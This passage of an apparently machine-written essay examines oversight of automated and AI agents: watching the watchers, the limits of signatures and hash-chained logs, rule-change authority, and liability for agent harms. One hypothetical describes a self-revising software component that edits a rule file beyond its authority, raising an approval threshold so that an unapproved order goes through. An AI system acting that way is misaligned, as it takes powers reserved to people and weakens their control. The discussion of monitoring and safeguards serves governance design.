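Even if the code matches the rule, someone can change the code, switch it off or ignore its alerts. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), which begins with two ancient views. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either. Plato had thought it absurd that the guardians of a city should need oversight. If Juvenal is right, a second guard appointed to watch the first also needs watching.

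*Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory, which treats an institution as a game that people play inside a larger one. In a purchasing system, for example, the small game is the buyer's choice of whether to ask for approval. In the larger game, the system's administrator can take a bribe to raise the approval threshold for an afternoon, and the auditor can ignore the change. The rules of the small game hold only if people in the larger game have reasons to uphold them.

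Suppose the bribe is $5,000 and the administrator would lose $60,000 if dismissed. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $6,000, so refusing is better. If the administrator believes that the auditor also takes bribes, and so puts the chance of discovery at only 5%, the expected loss falls to $3,000 and accepting is better. Each person's honesty therefore depends partly on what they expect of the others.

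Myerson suggests analysing such situations with "curb sets". A curb set is a set of strategies that includes every best response of people who expect everyone else to stay within it. Honest and corrupt ways of running the purchasing department could both be curb sets, and shared expectations may determine which prevails. The chain of guards therefore doesn't have to be endless. The administrator, the auditor and the finance director can watch each other, as long as each expects the others to act on what they see. Software can make misconduct easier to see, but the director may still refuse to dismiss a friend.

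Institutions also divide the work: different people write the rules, detect violations and decide on the response. With software, it is easy to split the work between programs without dividing control over it. In the simulated market with warnings and fines, one program looked for signs of collusion and another imposed the consequences under published rules. But if the same administrator's password can change both programs, bribing that administrator is enough to compromise both. A company can test its own arrangement by counting how many people would have to cooperate to let a forbidden order through unnoticed.

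Using AI agents to monitor other agents doesn't avoid the problem. Kolt points out that the monitoring agents are susceptible to the same risks, and that a failure could do more damage if people had come to rely on them.

Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to public agencies. When a single agency polices an industry, its decision not to act can effectively give a company immunity, and because such decisions are confidential, nobody can tell whether the agency had good reasons or was protecting the company. They would give several agencies overlapping powers and shared case files, and require an agency to publish an explanation when it drops certain important cases. They accept that this would cause some duplication. Two agencies may also make contradictory demands of a company, which is a real burden on companies trying to comply. A private marketplace could adopt a cheaper version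 by letting an outside body reopen cases that its own staff have closed.

### What signatures and logs prove

An outside auditor needs to know which rules were in force and what happened under them. Companies can provide some evidence of this with digital signatures and append-only logs, but people easily assume that these prove more than they do.

A valid signature on a rule file proves that someone used a particular key to sign exactly that file. If the finance director signs a file with a $10,000 threshold and a buyer changes the number to $15,000, the signature no longer matches, and a monitor that checks signatures will reject the file. But the signature doesn't prove that the director used the key, that the director had the power to set the threshold, or that the rule is lawful. It also doesn't prove that the monitor was using this file rather than an older one the director had also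 signed.

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Web browsers accepted that certificate because it had a valid signature made with DigiNotar's keys, which the attackers had no right to use.

An append-only log makes changes to old records detectable. Each entry comes with a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

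hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters entry 40, fingerprint 40 changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who wrote down fingerprint 100 beforehand can tell that someone has rewritten an earlier entry. If nobody outside the company has kept a fingerprint, the company can alter entry 40 and recompute the fingerprints from 40 onward without being detected. It can also show one log to the auditor and another to a supplier, and neither will notice unless they compare fingerprints.

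Even an intact log may be false or incomplete. An agent may have recorded an approval that the manager never gave, and an order placed by telephone may not appear at all, so the auditor has to compare the log with records that the company doesn't control, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices.

People can contest a rule more easily if they can read it, but a company may have good reason to hide the exact values that trigger a fraud check. It could publish the fingerprint of the complete rule file and show the file only to an auditor, who could confirm that the company had not changed those values after a dispute began.

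### Changing the rules

Hart's rules of change determine who may alter the other rules. King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, express them with Searle's formula. Just as a signature can count as an approval, a vote can count as changing a rule, but only in the right context. In their simplest example, two people called Ada and Bertrand form a government:

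Ada and Bertrand both vote for a change, and neither is a criminal ⇒ the rule changes

They first vote for a rule under which anyone found guilty becomes a criminal. Bertrand is then found guilty. When the two vote to repeal the rule, they vote just as before, but their votes no longer count as a repeal, so the rule stays. They can never change a rule again, because the example includes no way for Bertrand to stop being a criminal. Restrictions on who may amend the rules can prevent an institution from correcting its mistakes, so it needs a way to lift those restrictions.

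The framework keeps a separate version of history for each set of rules. If a parliament decides on Wednesday to change a rule from the previous Monday onwards, the framework computes what Monday and Tuesday would have looked like under the new rule, and can then check a condition that compares the two versions. King and colleagues use this to model a 2008 British law that retroactively taxed UK residents in foreign business partnerships. When they add the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on retroactive criminalisation as a condition, the amendment no longer takes effect.

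The result depends on how they translated the ban. Their condition blocks any change that creates a retroactive tax obligation, whereas the Convention's ban concerns criminal offences. The Court of Appeal in London upheld the actual tax change in 2011. Rules about changing rules can therefore contain the same translation errors as the rules they protect.

In the framework, an unauthorised change simply doesn't happen, and the institution carries on as before. On a computer it can happen, because the ability to edit a file is separate from the power to change the rule. This matters more if software revises the rules by itself. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) outline a component that compares the norms with the system's objectives and revises them while the system runs. In one example, cars may not exceed 15 km/h on a road 10 km long, but the objective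 is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes there. A driver who obeys the limit takes 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 20 km/h reduces this to 30. Such a revision is a *relaxation*, because the new norms forbid only part of what the old ones did:

Viol(new norms) ⊂ Viol(old norms)

Viol is the set of all possible courses of events that violate the norms. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 would have a similar effect, since more drivers would ignore the limit. But this would penalise drivers who obey the limit when breaking it would better serve the system's goals. The paper is a preliminary analysis without experiments and assumes perfect monitoring.

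Suppose the company gives such a component the objective of completing every purchase within two days. The component finds that approvals cause most of the delays, and edits the rule file to raise the threshold from $10,000 to $15,000. The company has authorised only the finance director to make that change:

| Event | Threshold in the file | Threshold in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | $10,000 | $10,000 |
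| The component edits the file | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| The director adopts the change | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Between the edit and the director's decision, the monitor lets a $14,000 order through without approval. Every program has worked as designed and the log is complete, yet the order breaks the company's rule. If the director rejects the change, the company can quickly restore the file, but it may still have to pay suppliers who had no reason to doubt the orders.

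The company could prevent this by letting the component only propose changes and having the monitor accept only files that the director has signed. If that is too slow, the director could let the component set the threshold anywhere from $9,000 to $12,000 but keep control of that range. *Governing Governance* offers a formal method for arrangements like this, in which higher-level institutions limit the rules that lower-level ones may make. When a lower-level rule breaks those limits, the paper's software searches for the smallest set of changes that would fix the problem and stay close to what the designers intended. Someone with the power to amend the rule would still have to adopt the changes.

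### Repairing the harm

Suppose a seller's AI agent ships a bakery a cheaper oven part than it promised. The oven fails, and the bakery loses $6,000 in sales. The marketplace suspends the agent the same day, but the bakery is still $6,000 short, and the seller sets up a replacement agent for $50, perhaps with the same instructions. A monitor can also cause a loss by wrongly blocking an order after the supplier has bought the materials. Robodebt's victims were still waiting for compensation years after the government stopped the scheme.

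Making the principal liable can compensate the victim and give the principal a reason to take more care, the two aims Kolt identifies. Suppose the seller's agent handles 10,000 orders a year and one in 1,000 causes a $6,000 loss, for a total of $60,000. Better testing would cost $20,000 and prevent half of these losses. It would save the seller only $250 if the sole consequence were replacing a suspended agent ten times a year, but $30,000 if the seller had to pay for the harm, which would make the testing worth its cost.

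Kolt looks to the American law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, for suitable rules. A principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its actual authority or that the principal later ratifies, and for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. The negligence rule is especially useful for AI agents, because few companies authorise an agent to mislead customers but many may test it too little. Kolt treats these rules as a model, since existing agency law applies only to agents that are legal persons.

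Applying agency law unchanged to AI agents could reward carelessness. Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that a principal's liability depends on its control over the agent. A company might then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the bakery's case, the developer may have seen in tests that its model misdescribes products, and the seller could have restricted what the agent was allowed to promise, so both might have to pay. The victim also has to find them, which would be easier if each agent were registered under an identified person or organisation, as the Autonomy Under Law Architecture proposes.

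The law usually limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents, because a company could escape liability by arguing that its agent's behaviour was hard to predict. Without the limit, however, companies would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and some might abandon useful agents. Kolt also warns that a higher standard of care for specialised agents might lead large developers to leave them to smaller companies that build them less safely.

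Compensation also doesn't correct the fault that caused the harm. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to be able to order changes to harmful products, much as they can order a manufacturer to fix a defective car. The company would first propose its own remedy. If the regulator rejected it and the company had no acceptable alternative, the regulator could take the product off the market. An order to change the product could cover the instructions that all of the seller's agents share.

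A large company may treat even large payments as a cost of doing business. Cohen and colleagues would therefore hold individuals responsible too. In industries with a record of serious harm, executives would be liable even for violations they didn't know about. Other managers would be liable only if they knew of a specific and severe risk and substantially helped to create the harmful feature. They could defend themselves by showing that they had formally objected in time. The rule for executives is harsh on someone who took every sensible precaution, but it removes the incentive to avoid learning about violations.

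After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain began requiring senior managers in finance to state what they are responsible for. Cohen and colleagues report that scholars have found few cases against individuals, low penalties and long delays. An AI company could likewise name a manager for every agent it runs, but this would do little to deter violations if regulators rarely brought cases.
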